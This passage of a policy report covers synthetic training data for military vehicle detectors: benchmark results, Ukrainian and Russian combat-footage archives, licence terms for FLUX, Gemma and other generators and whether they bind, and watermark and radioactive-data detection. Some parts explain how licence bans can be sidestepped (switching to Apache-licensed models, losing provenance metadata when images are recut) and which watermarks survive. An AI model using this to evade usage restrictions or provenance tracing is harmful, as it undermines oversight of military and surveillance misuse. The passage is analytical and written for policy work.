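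With eight photographs, using Mask R-CNN instead of the 2026 study's newer detector made about as much difference (8.4 points) as adding generated images to the newer detector's training data (8.0). Mask R-CNN scored 71.3 when trained on the photographs alone, while the newer detector scored 70.9 with generated images added. With 24 photographs and no synthetic images, Grounding DINO scored 90.2, above the 2026 study's best result of 89.3, which used both simulation and generated images. The comparison is rough, because TNO trained the detectors differently and gave Mask R-CNN the vehicles' exact outlines as well as boxes. Generated images might also have improved the older detectors.

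The benefit of simulation depends on the quality of the 3D models. Heslinga and colleagues used models supplied by the Dutch Ministry of Defence. In *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues examined the effect of crude models. Their T-90 model had 12,261 polygons, the flat faces that make up its surface, while their model of the M109, an American howitzer, had 625. Detectors trained on simulated data alone identified some vehicles correctly up to 85 per cent of the time and others never, and they generally did better on vehicles with detailed models. When the team simplified the models to about 1,000 polygons, Mask R-CNN's mAP50 fell from 44.0 to between 35.9 and 40.1.

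Simulation is therefore a weaker alternative for someone who lacks a ministry's files. Generators were trained on few military images, so they are likely to need extra training before they are useful, according to *Generative AI methods for synthesis of image data to train AI*, a TNO review by Fokkinga, Eker and colleagues.

### Close-up photographs and views from drones

The TNO photographs mostly show vehicles close up, so the main difficulty is telling similar vehicles apart rather than finding them. Fokkinga and colleagues conclude that synthetic images mainly helped with identifying vehicles and did little to help locate them. A drone operator often has the opposite problem of deciding whether a few pixels are a vehicle at all.

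The test probably favoured the generator as well, because web photographs tend to show vehicles close up and from the front, which is also how FLUX draws them by default. With 24 photographs, making FLUX follow outlines from many angles lowered the score for generated images alone from 57.7 to 55.8. The team suspects this was because the more varied views were less like the test photographs. The same variety might have helped if the test photographs had been taken from above.

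The test also provided little information about mistakes that could kill civilians. Its photographs all came from a search for the 15 military vehicles, so a high score shows that a detector can tell a T-90 from a Leopard, but is little evidence of whether it would mistake a tractor or a fuel lorry for a military vehicle.

Two studies used images closer to a drone's view. Snel, Eker and colleagues (2025), in *Data augmentation for vehicle detection with diffusion-based object inpainting*, started with 1,000 drone frames of ordinary street traffic, in which cars far outnumber everything else. A generator replaced some of the cars with buses, trucks or vans modelled on vehicles in other frames. The team compared 32 mixtures of real and altered frames with the real frames alone, counting detections as correct at a lenient overlap threshold of 0.25.

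Training on the real frames alone gave an mAP of 23.7. Adding ten generated buses for every real one raised the mAP by 2.5 points and the score for buses from 12.5 to 16.8. The best mixture, with one generated vehicle for each real bus, truck and van, raised the mAP by 3.4 points. But all eight mixtures that added only vans lowered it, by as much as 8.3 points. Vans look like cars, and the detector began to confuse the two. Placing new vehicles in the same 1,000 frames also adds no new streets or weather, which may be why large additions often hurt performance.

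A similar mistake would be more serious if it meant confusing military and civilian lorries. Snel and colleagues found visible faults in about 4% of the inserted vehicles and removed none of them, so filtering out the faulty ones might have improved the results.

The second study, *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024), is by Felter, Sustaita and Starling, a cadet and two faculty members at the US Military Academy at West Point. They trained a detector to find only tanks, using 508 real drone-style battlefield images from public collections, most of them apparently from the war in Ukraine. They then added either 810 images from Stable Diffusion or 1,254 from a game engine, some of the latter taken from other people's YouTube clips.

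Adding either generated or game-engine images to the training data improved the detector by roughly 10 per cent. On 183 real images, the detector scored 70.0 with generated images and 71.9 with game-engine images. This small difference is weak evidence that game-engine images are better, since there were more of them in training and the generated images did better on a separate set of 193 real images. Training on synthetic images alone again gave worse results. Some of the generated tanks had no gun, but the team kept them because error-free images were so hard to produce.

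At TNO, with 24 photographs per vehicle, simulation also beat generated images by about 2 points. The West Point team had little experience with the game engine and no 3D models from a ministry, but its detector only had to recognise a tank, not tell one type from another. A small team can therefore build a crude detector using either simulation or real battlefield images.

Many military drones also use infrared cameras, which the TNO comparison did not cover. According to the review by Fokkinga and colleagues, simulating sensors other than ordinary cameras often requires custom software. Researchers have started working on generated substitutes. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite 2026 papers on converting ordinary drone images to infrared and on editing images to help detect camouflaged vehicles.

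### Footage from the war in Ukraine

Real footage of armoured vehicles is now abundant for those allowed to use it. OCHI, a nonprofit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of footage since 2022, its founder said in a report by The Japan Times (2024). The supply has grown since then. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October. Troops upload video of their strikes to DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, where specialists check it. If each October hit has its own video, about 346 videos arrived every hour, nearly as many as the 360 photographs in TNO's larger training set.

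Ukraine has begun to share this material. In March its defence minister announced that allies could use battlefield data to train drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). In August Britain became the first foreign partner of Avengers AI Labs, the platform where Ukraine trains such models. According to Livingstone's *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026), the platform holds more than 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. That is about 14,000 times the number of photographs TNO had for training. The British government has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, especially for drones that must work when communications or satellite navigation fail.

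*Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the companies train their models while the data stays inside Ukraine's protected system. According to United24 Media, developers submit their code to a secure platform instead of handling the video, and Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it after a delay. Ukraine can set these conditions because it holds the only copy of the collection. Makers of generated datasets don't have to meet conditions set by a custodian.

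Even when access is controlled, the data can be used outside the war. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* lists the first pilot projects, including one that combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The system will first protect a British defence site from "protestors and hostile actors", and the government suggests airports, prisons and railways as later sites. Real battlefield data can therefore move into domestic surveillance with both governments' approval, and a rule covering only generated data would not apply.

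A second source is Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling firm in Virginia, which announced in June that it had more than half a million hours of labelled drone footage from Ukraine, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026). Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can train models on it. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, did not disclose where the footage came from, so it is unclear who agreed to its sale. Kant argues that real footage captures conditions that no simulation can copy. The TNO results partly support this, but his company is selling the footage.

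Russia has a similar platform. In October its Defence Ministry gave more than 40 developers of drone systems access to a shared archive of combat video, according to Коммерсантъ's *Минобороны открыло разработчикам доступ к архиву видео с дронов* (2026). The Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi reports in *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* that the archive has footage from several kinds of drone and a common labelling standard. Developers return their results to the platform, which checks their format. Militarnyi relies on the ministry's announcement, so there is no independent evidence of how large or how well labelled the archive is. A large archive is plausible, though, because Russia has also been filming the war.

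For armies with such archives, generated pictures of common vehicles probably add very little. The gain at TNO had already fallen to 2.8 points with 24 photographs per vehicle, and in the classifier studies it shrank to almost nothing once real images were plentiful. But the archives show the equipment, seasons and landscapes of one war, and Felter and colleagues warn that vehicles, terrain and weather may all be different in the next one. An army preparing for that war might use a generator to put known vehicles into unfamiliar surroundings. The TNO test did not measure this use, because its training and test photographs were similar.

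### Users with neither footage nor simulation

The published tests come from institutions that have alternatives to generated images. TNO can get 3D models from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, and West Point belongs to an army whose suppliers can buy labelled footage from Ukraine. Neither result directly shows how generated images would help a force without such alternatives.

Many states, small arms companies and armed groups are not part of these arrangements. Few have non-public footage of the war in Ukraine, and some have no 3D modellers. They can still search the web for photographs, download labelled battlefield images as the West Point team did, or take tanks from a game engine, so for a common vehicle such as the T-90, an image generator is only one of several convenient sources of training data.

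Generated images matter most to a user who has a few photographs of a vehicle, cannot get more and has no 3D model of it. A small state might be in this position if a neighbour displayed a new armoured vehicle at a parade. Even then, the benefit would probably be smaller than the 8.0 points measured at TNO. Eight photographs of one parade would show the vehicle on the same street, in the same light and from similar angles, and a generator trained on them might repeat all of this. The state also could not be sure that its detector worked, because it would have no separate photographs to test it on.

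Such users, such as the small state in the example or a company that protects aid convoys, may want the detector for defence. Refusing them generated images would not affect the larger neighbour, which has its own drones and archives. It could delay an armed group that wanted to find a government's new vehicles, but the length of the delay is unknown because the group would also need drones, operators and someone to train the detector.

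Generators could become more useful to this group. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest varying the viewpoint with outlines from real photographs, or with rough layouts, instead of 3D models. If that worked as well as the models do, the gain for a user with eight photographs and no simulation would rise from 8.0 points to about 13. Generators that build 3D models from pictures would have a similar effect, and developers of driving software already use generators to help make their 3D models. The users with the fewest alternatives would then get much of what TNO now gets from a ministry's files, though they would still need the eight photographs.

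## What release terms and licences say about generated data, and whether they bind

FLUX.1 [dev], the generator TNO used for its vehicle pictures, has a licence that forbids military use. Such terms are probably the easiest way to control generated data, since a developer can write them without waiting for a government to act. An output restriction limits what people may do with generated content, and a behavioural-use clause forbids named uses, such as surveillance; the FLUX licence contains both.

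### The FLUX terms

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* lets people use the model's outputs "for any purpose (including for commercial purposes), except as expressly prohibited herein". A later section forbids using, copying or distributing the model, or "any data produced by" it, for commercial or production purposes, military purposes, surveillance or biometric processing.

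The bans on military use and surveillance are consistent with the permission, because they are express prohibitions. The commercial ban contradicts it, because the permission expressly allows commercial use. The licence defines "Outputs" but not "data", so someone who wanted to train a military detector could argue that "data" must mean something narrower than the pictures, or else the permission to use outputs commercially would have no effect. Courts often read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. But a judge could also let the commercial permission stand and keep the other bans, which seems more likely because a picture is data in any ordinary sense and the licence never expressly permits military use.

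Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers newer models such as the larger version of FLUX.2 [klein], still contains the contradiction. Under the older licence, a use did not count as non-commercial if the user earned money from the model's output. The newer licence removes output from that test, apparently because the company wants people to be able to sell the pictures they generate.

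The surveillance ban, unlike the military ban, extends to research and development, so it would cover a university team that trains a pedestrian tracker on FLUX pictures to study camera networks. Fine-tuned versions fall under the same restrictions as the original model. Anyone who passes on the model must include the licence, but nobody has to attach it to the pictures, so a dataset can circulate without any terms. A user who breaks the licence loses it automatically and must stop using the model, but no clause requires them to delete the pictures or a detector trained on them. Federal Trade Commission settlements, by contrast, have made companies delete trained models.

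Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), revised on 4 August, prohibits using FLUX models or services, including their output, for any military, surveillance or law enforcement purpose, or for biometric processing. The two licences do not mention law enforcement, so the policy also rules out uses such as a police detector for stolen cars trained on FLUX output. Users also may not remove the signed metadata or watermarks that record where an output came from. Read strictly, this could forbid ordinary data preparation, because cutting images into squares, as the muskox team did, will often discard the metadata.

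According to the policy, anyone who uses any FLUX model agrees to it. That is doubtful for people who accepted the FLUX.1 [dev] licence earlier, because both sides must sign any change to that licence. It is also doubtful for the models Black Forest Labs released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows any use. These models include FLUX.1 [schnell], a faster relative of FLUX.1 [dev], and the smaller version of FLUX.2 [klein].

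A user who wants to avoid the military ban can therefore switch models, perhaps with little loss of quality. In the test by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, FLUX.1 [schnell] made only slightly worse training data than FLUX.1 [dev], though the gap might be wider after fine-tuning.

In their military study, Fokkinga and colleagues mention neither the FLUX.1 [dev] licence nor any separate permission. The omission is not evidence of a breach, because anyone can ask Black Forest Labs for a different licence and a research paper need not report one. It is also debatable whether a published experiment on web photographs serves a military purpose in the licence's sense. The study appeared in April, before the company revised its usage policy. But a reader cannot tell which military projects have permission, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the ban works.

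### Bans on rivals and bans on harm

Developers restrict outputs both to limit competition and to prevent harmful uses. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found that 22 tried to stop rivals from benefiting. Six forbade training other models on their outputs, and 16 forbade using the model to build a competing service. Only seven explicitly prohibited weapons-related content, and seven prohibited surveillance. Twenty-six prohibited disinformation and 26 prohibited harassment, which are more likely to embarrass a developer.

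Licence terms that ban using a model's outputs to train competing models mostly don't cover the systems that worry governments. FLUX's ban, for example, does not apply to a tank detector, because a detector doesn't compete with an image generator. Broader bans can restrict civilian uses while leaving military ones open. Cohere's 2024 terms for Aya Expanse, an open language model, prohibited generating synthetic data for commercial purposes, including to train products. That would have stopped a company that inspects steel parts from generating training data, but might not have stopped an army, because an army sells nothing.

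Many bans on harm also leave a gap because they concern the content of an output. A picture of a lorry in fog is harmless content whoever trains on it, so only a ban on its later use can cover it. Klyman found a few bans of this kind. Google prohibited "tracking or monitoring people without their consent", and the research institute AI2 singled out military surveillance. Developers can remove such bans, as OpenAI reportedly did in January 2024 when it deleted a line in its policy against "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with armed forces easier. They can also waive their terms for a particular customer in a private contract, so the public policy may not apply.

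The *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) cover Google's Gemma open language models up to version 3, one of which TNO used to caption its photographs. Google claims no rights in the outputs. But if someone trains another model on Gemma's synthetic data to make it perform like Gemma, that model counts as a derivative and the use restrictions pass to it. This rule would cover a rival chatbot but probably not a classifier that finds calls to strike, which does one narrow job and does not perform like Gemma.

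In April 2026 Google replaced these terms for new models, releasing *Gemma 4* (2026) under Apache 2.0 so that developers would not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". The terms still depend on how the model is accessed. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, Dawid_M asked on Google's developer forum about using Gemma 4 through Google's own service, and was told that the service's terms and prohibited-use policy applied. Someone who downloads the same model has only the Apache licence to follow.

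The table compares the FLUX terms with those of other generators. Terms change often, so each row has a date.

| Generator | Terms as of | Training other models on outputs | Examples of harmful uses the terms forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 2024 | Forbidden if the new model competes with FLUX.1 [dev] | Military, surveillance and biometric uses |
| BLOOM, under a BigScience OpenRAIL licence | 2024 | No explicit ban | Predicting whether someone will commit a crime; no explicit ban on weapons |
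| Llama (Meta) | 2024 | Forbidden for other language models until version 3.1, then allowed if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | Weapons; inferring sensitive personal information without the necessary consent |
| Gemma, before version 4 | April 2026 | Allowed, but restrictions pass to models trained to perform like Gemma | Content that violates other people's rights |
| Gemma 4, downloaded | April 2026 | Allowed | None |
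| Qwen (Alibaba) | 2024–2025 | Forbidden for Qwen-VL in 2024; allowed under the family's open-source licences | None under the open-source licences |
| Gemini, a closed service | 2024 | Forbidden if the new model competes with Google's services | Tracking people without their consent |

Several capable model families come without restrictions, including the one that contains Qwen-Image, the newest generator that Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested. One developer's ban therefore does little to limit the supply of training data unless that developer's generator is clearly better than the others.

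### How common the clauses are

Behavioural-use clauses spread quickly after 2022. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, examined 174,163 licensed models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. In January 2024, 24.0 per cent had a responsible-AI licence, the main family of licences with such clauses, up from 1 per cent in September 2022. Text-to-image models were the most common kind with such a licence, largely because Stable Diffusion had one.

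The share has since fallen. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) looked at 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1 per cent had behavioural-use clauses, while 61.5 per cent had ordinary open-source licences. About 78,000 models therefore had behavioural-use clauses, nearly twice as many as in 2024 but fewer than one in twenty of all the models on the site. The two studies may not have sorted licences in the same way, so the comparison is rough.

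McDuff and colleagues ran a website where people could build a licence from a menu of clauses, and users created 308 licences in 14 months. Clauses about warfare, injury and death, the most relevant here, were among the least popular. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm. Someone releasing an image generator might think the same, since the harm would come from a detector that somebody else trains on its images.

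McDuff and colleagues call the tools for checking whether users obey these licences "severely lacking". Software can scan code to find where a model is used, but not what it is used for. Generated training data is even harder to trace, because a detector trained on it need not contain any part of the generator. McDuff and colleagues also note that no court had tested the clauses.

### Why a court might not enforce them

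A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, whereas a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Ordinary software licences are strong because the programmer owns the copyright in the code. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that the developers of generative models probably own no copyright in either the outputs or the model weights.

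The US Copyright Office requires a human author for copyright. Its 2023 guidance compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, with the machine determining how they are carried out. So the person who typed the prompt will often have no copyright in the picture, and the company that built the generator has an even weaker claim. Many companies assign users whatever rights they have in the outputs, which may be none.

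Whether copyright protects a model's weights is a closer question. Training produces these billions of numbers automatically, and nobody chooses them individually. Yet courts have long protected the binary code of ordinary programs, which people can't read either. Henderson and Lemley answer that binary code comes from code a person wrote, whereas weights do not. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can usually replace it.

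Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract. Clicking "accept" before a download usually creates one. But people often re-upload open models without the terms, and someone who downloads such a copy may not have agreed to them.

Even a valid contract can be unenforceable in the United States, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Lawyers call this preemption, and American courts disagree about how far it goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court in Chicago held that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only those who agree to it. In contrast, the appeals court in New York held in 2022 that copyright law overrode the terms of service of Genius, a lyrics website that did not own the lyrics but had accused Google of copying its transcriptions. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected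 claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that collected and sold its users' public posts. The judge thought X was trying to set up a private copyright system.

Bans on training rival models closely resemble the Genius and X cases, and Henderson and Lemley expect them to fare worst in court. A company would be using a contract to control copies of material it doesn't own in order to limit competition, which courts dislike for separate reasons.

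Bans on harmful uses are more likely to hold up, because they restrict the purpose of use, which copyright law does not deal with. By this reasoning, the FLUX ban is partly vulnerable, because it forbids people to "copy" and "reproduce" generated data as well as to "use" it for military purposes, and copyright controls copying and reproduction. The outcome might depend on where the case was heard. The FLUX licence is governed by Delaware law but does not specify a court. Google's older Gemma terms require disputes to be heard in the courts of Santa Clara County, which is in the same federal district as the court that ruled against X.

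Preemption is an American doctrine, and a dispute over the Dutch or German projects might never reach an American court. The problem of third parties also arises outside American law. Suppose a student accepts the FLUX licence, generates 10,000 labelled pictures of tanks and posts them online. An arms company downloads the pictures and trains a detector on them. The company never agreed to the licence, and if the pictures have no copyright, it did not infringe by copying them.

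Black Forest Labs could still sue the student, because its licence forbids users to "permit, assist or cause" a third party to do what it prohibits. That wording is stricter than usual, since most developers do not restrict the sharing of outputs. But a student who knew nothing of the arms company would have a good defence, Black Forest Labs would struggle to prove its losses from the detector, and suing the student would not stop the company.

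Henderson and Lemley considered other legal routes and found that they offered little help. For example, since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, breaking a public website's terms has not in itself counted as hacking under the main federal computer-crime law.

### What has happened in practice

As far as Henderson and Lemley knew, by late 2024 no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over breaches of its terms. People had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which its licence would seem to forbid, but the company behind it did not sue them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue websites offering such images. After its first Llama model leaked, Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting copies, but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

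Cost is a poor explanation, since some of these developers are among the richest companies. Henderson and Lemley suggest that the developers have more to lose than to gain from suing. Many of them collect training data from websites whose terms forbid it. Winning a case about terms of use would make it easier for others to enforce such terms against them, and losing would show that their own terms are weak.

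Some terms have an effect even without a court ruling. A company that runs its model as a service can close a user's account, as OpenAI did in January 2024 with the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate. Determined users can return under new accounts, as they did in the distillation dispute. Klyman expects most corporate users of open models to comply with the terms because their lawyers would rather avoid the risk. A defence contractor that wants to sell to a European ministry might well avoid FLUX.1 [dev] or pay for permission.

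Henderson and Lemley think a narrow, specific ban on a harmful use could bind someone who accepted it, particularly in a court that follows the Chicago ruling. They still advise governments not to rely on such terms, because companies will probably enforce the bans that protect their business before the ones that protect the public, and even unenforceable terms can frighten off honest safety researchers. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban them directly.

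That advice is sound for uses that a legislature is willing to ban, but few legislatures would ban their own army's target recognition. For military systems, a developer's terms may be the only rules, and they mostly influence contractors in countries with working courts. Armed groups and secret police have little reason to care about a licence, so the terms have the least effect on the users governments most want to stop.

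### What a developer can see and stop

If a court is unlikely to help, a developer's control over generated data depends on how it releases the generator.

| Release choice | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Service on the developer's own computers | Every prompt and output, and the account behind them | Requests and accounts, but not the use of pictures already delivered |
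| Service run by a cloud company | What the cloud company passes on | What the cloud company agrees to stop |
| Weights installed for a known customer | Who the customer is, and whatever the contract allows it to inspect | Future supply; anything else may need a court |
| Open weights with a behavioural-use clause | Published work and complaints | Nothing directly; it has to persuade or sue |
| Open weights under Apache 2.0 | Published work and complaints | Nothing |

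A provider can see how its model is used far more easily when it runs the model as a hosted service. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits dangerous or illegal activities, and Google says on its help pages that it uses software and human reviewers to look for violations. These checks can catch requests that are suspicious in themselves, but most requests for training data are not.

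Users sometimes state their purpose in the prompt. The TNO team asked GPT-4 for "realistic military vehicle image captions for AI training", so anyone at OpenAI who read the prompt would have known what the captions were for. But OpenAI had reportedly dropped its general ban on military uses by early 2024, and so had less reason to object. Seeing a request helps a developer prevent misuse only if it has a rule against the request and wants to apply it.

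Klyman points out that enforcing a policy closely means reading what users type, which may include private or confidential material. A wildlife agency or a steel company might reasonably refuse to send its pictures to a service that does this. Enforcement is also harder for cloud companies, which offer models from many developers with different rules. Amazon's cloud service carried models from seven developers, and Klyman found little evidence that such companies enforce each developer's policy separately.

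Releasing open weights removes almost all of this control, and a licence can't restore it. Black Forest Labs can end a user's licence, but the model files stay on the user's computer. It can learn of projects like TNO's because the researchers publish them and name the generator, but it would have no such evidence of a user who kept the work private.

A developer can install a model's weights on the premises of known customers, as the German company Aleph Alpha has done. Writers on release decisions seldom discuss this middle course between publishing the weights and keeping them in-house. The developer knows who has the model and has a signed contract, which courts are more likely to enforce than terms on a website. This arrangement would suit a generator fine-tuned on military vehicles, but it would be of little use for a general-purpose one while others of similar quality are free to download.

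### A lawsuit and an audit

One well-chosen lawsuit could answer most of the legal questions. A model developer would sue two companies. The first accepted a licence that forbids surveillance, used the model to generate street scenes, and trained a tracker on them for a police force. The second bought the same images without seeing the licence and trained its own tracker. The developer would ask the court to stop both uses, so it would not need to prove a financial loss.

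If the court ruled that copyright law overrides the ban, developers would be left with account closures and private contracts, and anyone who wanted a binding rule would have to ask a legislature for one. If it enforced the ban against the first company only, the terms would restrain contractors who generate their own data but not those who buy it through a middleman. If it enforced the ban against both companies, the terms would still apply after the data was sold. That ruling would also strengthen bans on training rival models, which is a good reason to be wary of it. Any ruling would bind only some American courts until the Supreme Court took up the question.

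Few developers seem eager to bring such a case, so an audit is more likely to produce evidence soon. Researchers could collect every paper from the past two years that reports training a military, surveillance or face recognition system on generated pictures, and a matching set of civilian papers. For each paper, they would record the generator and its licence and ask the team whether it had separate permission. Developers could help by publishing how many permissions they have granted and how many licences they have ended.

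If the military and surveillance teams used restricted generators much less often than the civilian teams, or usually had permission, the terms would be changing behaviour even without court enforcement. If both groups chose generators in the same way and hardly anyone had asked for permission, the terms would be having very little effect. The audit would probably overestimate compliance, because it would miss secret projects, whose builders have the least reason to comply.

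## Whether training on generated data can be detected

An audit of published papers would miss secret projects. To enforce a rule against such projects, an investigator would need evidence from the training images or the finished system. Investigators can often tell whether a single picture or text came from a generator, but it is much harder to tell whether a tank detector was trained on ten thousand generated pictures, because the detector outputs only boxes and labels.

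### Metadata and watermarks

Providers can attach a cryptographically signed record of origin to each file they generate, so anyone can check who signed it and whether the file has been changed since. The main standard for these records comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Black Forest Labs' hosted service adds C2PA records to its pictures, according to NVIDIA's page on FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model. That commitment doesn't cover the version that people download and run themselves.

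The record of a picture's origin is stored in the file beside the pixels, so software that writes a new file often leaves it out. Engineers preparing a training set write new files whenever they cut pictures into squares, shrink them, convert them to one format, paste objects onto new backgrounds or pack thousands of pictures into a single data file. A missing record is therefore no evidence that a camera took the picture. Even a record that survived would leave nothing in the trained model, because training software reads only the pixels and labels.

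A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels. Some systems add it to the finished picture, as Google's SynthID-Image does according to *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026). Others add it earlier. A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. *SERUM* (Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2026) mixes a secret noise pattern into that starting noise and trains a small network to recognise its effect on the finished picture. With the network set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked pictures, it still caught more than 99 per cent of marked ones after a quarter of each had been cropped away and the rest rescaled. Detection rates for four other watermarks after the same crop ranged from about 5 to 100 per cent, so not every watermark would survive if pictures were cropped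 this way for a training set.

A hosted service could also give each customer a separate pattern. With 9,045 simulated users, SERUM identified the right one for 99.79 per cent of unaltered pictures. In principle, a service could trace a set of tank pictures posted online to the account that generated them. The investigator would have to judge the set as a whole, since a detector with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag about 100 of 10,000 real photographs.

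Watermarks can also mislead. *Reject and Report* (2026) warns that a forger who has one marked picture can put its watermark on others, so a mark alone does not prove which generator made a picture. A rival could plant marked pictures in an innocent company's dataset.

Text can be watermarked through the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method that uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select a "green" part of the vocabulary, for example a quarter of it, before each new token. The model then becomes slightly more likely to choose a green token. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting green tokens. One sample passage had 28, while a human writer would have used about 9.

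### Testing a language model for a trace

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, borrowed the term "radioactive" from medical tracers to describe data that leaves a detectable mark in any model trained on it. Watermarked text is radioactive in this sense because a language model trained on it picks up a weak preference for the "green" tokens that the watermark favors.

An auditor can look for this preference with a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model's choices have nothing to do with the secret key. If so, the model should pick green tokens at the rate γ, the green share of the vocabulary. The auditor gives the model n different passages, measures the average probability g that its next token is green, and calculates how surprising the excess is. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple, cautious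 formula for the p-value:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

A trace too weak to see in a page of text can be very strong evidence in a large sample. Suppose γ is 0.25 and the suspect model's average is 0.27. With 1,000 passages, p is exp(−0.8), or 0.45, which is no evidence. With 10,000 passages it is exp(−8), or 0.0003, and with 25,000 it is exp(−20), or about two in a billion.

The p-value is the chance of seeing an excess at least this large if the model never learned from marked text, not the chance that the model's developer is innocent. An auditor who tested 1,000 models that had never learned from marked text and flagged every one with a p-value below 0.01 would wrongly flag about ten, so researchers in this field often require a p-value below 10⁻⁵.

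The passages must also be distinct, because scoring repeated word sequences counts the same evidence many times. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports that when some checks for repetition were left out, models not trained on watermarked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. With the checks in place, the average was close to 0.5, as expected for such models.

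Their main experiment resembles distillation. Meta's Llama 2 generated about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, and the team fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. The table shows the smallest share of marked pairs that the test could detect, depending on what the auditor had access to.

| Auditor's access to the suspect model | Original developer kept the texts it supplied | Original developer did not keep them |
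|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% (p below 10⁻³⁰) | 5% (p below 10⁻⁵) |
| Answers only | 1% (p below 10⁻¹⁰) | 10% (p below 10⁻⁵) |

The smallest share of watermarked training text tested was 1 per cent, or about 1,000 pairs. An auditor who could see only the model's answers needed roughly 10,000 queries. Detection also depends on the design of the watermark. When all the training text was marked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ if the green list depended on one preceding token, but about 0.04 if it depended on four. It also helps if the auditor knows what kind of text the suspect used. After training on marked English text, the model showed a much weaker trace when prompted in other languages, with a p-value of 0.008 in the worst case.

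A stronger watermark usually makes the text worse, which gives developers a reason not to use one. Xu and colleagues reduce this loss of quality by favouring green tokens that a student model is likely to learn. At the same accuracy on maths problems, detection gave a p-value of 0.01 with their method and 0.09 with the ordinary watermark. They also observe that companies accusing each other of distillation lack statistically sound ways to support the claim. Anthropic, for example, based its accusations on account records.

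Training on generated data may be detectable without a watermark. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares a student model's answers with those of four candidate teachers. For all 19 students in a controlled experiment, the true teacher matched far more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance, with p-values below 10⁻⁷⁰. Identification was less reliable when the distiller had used heavily customised instructions, and even with an adjustment for this, the method found the right teacher for only three of four students. A low p-value also shows only that the student resembles one candidate more than the other three, which could happen if it had learned from a fifth model closely related to that candidate.

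### Image generators that learn from marked images

The trace is less dependable in image generators. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, and their colleagues have done much of the work. They generate watermarked pictures with one model, train a second model on them, and check the second model's pictures for the watermark. The table shows how often they found it with a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked pictures, so a result of 1 per cent is no better than chance.

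| Source of the marked images | Second model | Watermark found in the second model's images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, three watermarks | Stable Diffusion | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion, one of the same watermarks | Small model that works directly on pixels | 80 |
| Models that build a picture piece by piece | Same design | 29–38 |
| Stable Diffusion with SERUM | Older Stable Diffusion, small added layers trained | 52 |
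| Stable Diffusion with SERUM | Older Stable Diffusion, fully fine-tuned | 77 |
| Stable Diffusion with SERUM | SANA, a different generator | 97 |

The first three rows come from Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each picture, and they found that the watermarks disappeared while the second model was learning from those versions, even when it trained on a single marked picture for 800 rounds. A year later, *SERUM* showed that a different watermark could survive the same kind of training. *BitMark* (2025) reports rates of about 97 per cent or more, including for a Stable Diffusion model trained on another generator's pictures. *HMARK* (2025) suggests that some marks last because a diffusion model learns what pictures depict and so tends to reproduce a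 mark that changes their content.

Even the lower rates would be strong evidence across many pictures. If an auditor generated 100 pictures and found the watermark in 36 instead of the expected one, the result would almost certainly not be due to chance. This would help a developer whose rival had built a competing generator, but it would not work on a tank detector, which produces no pictures to check.

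### Classifiers and detectors

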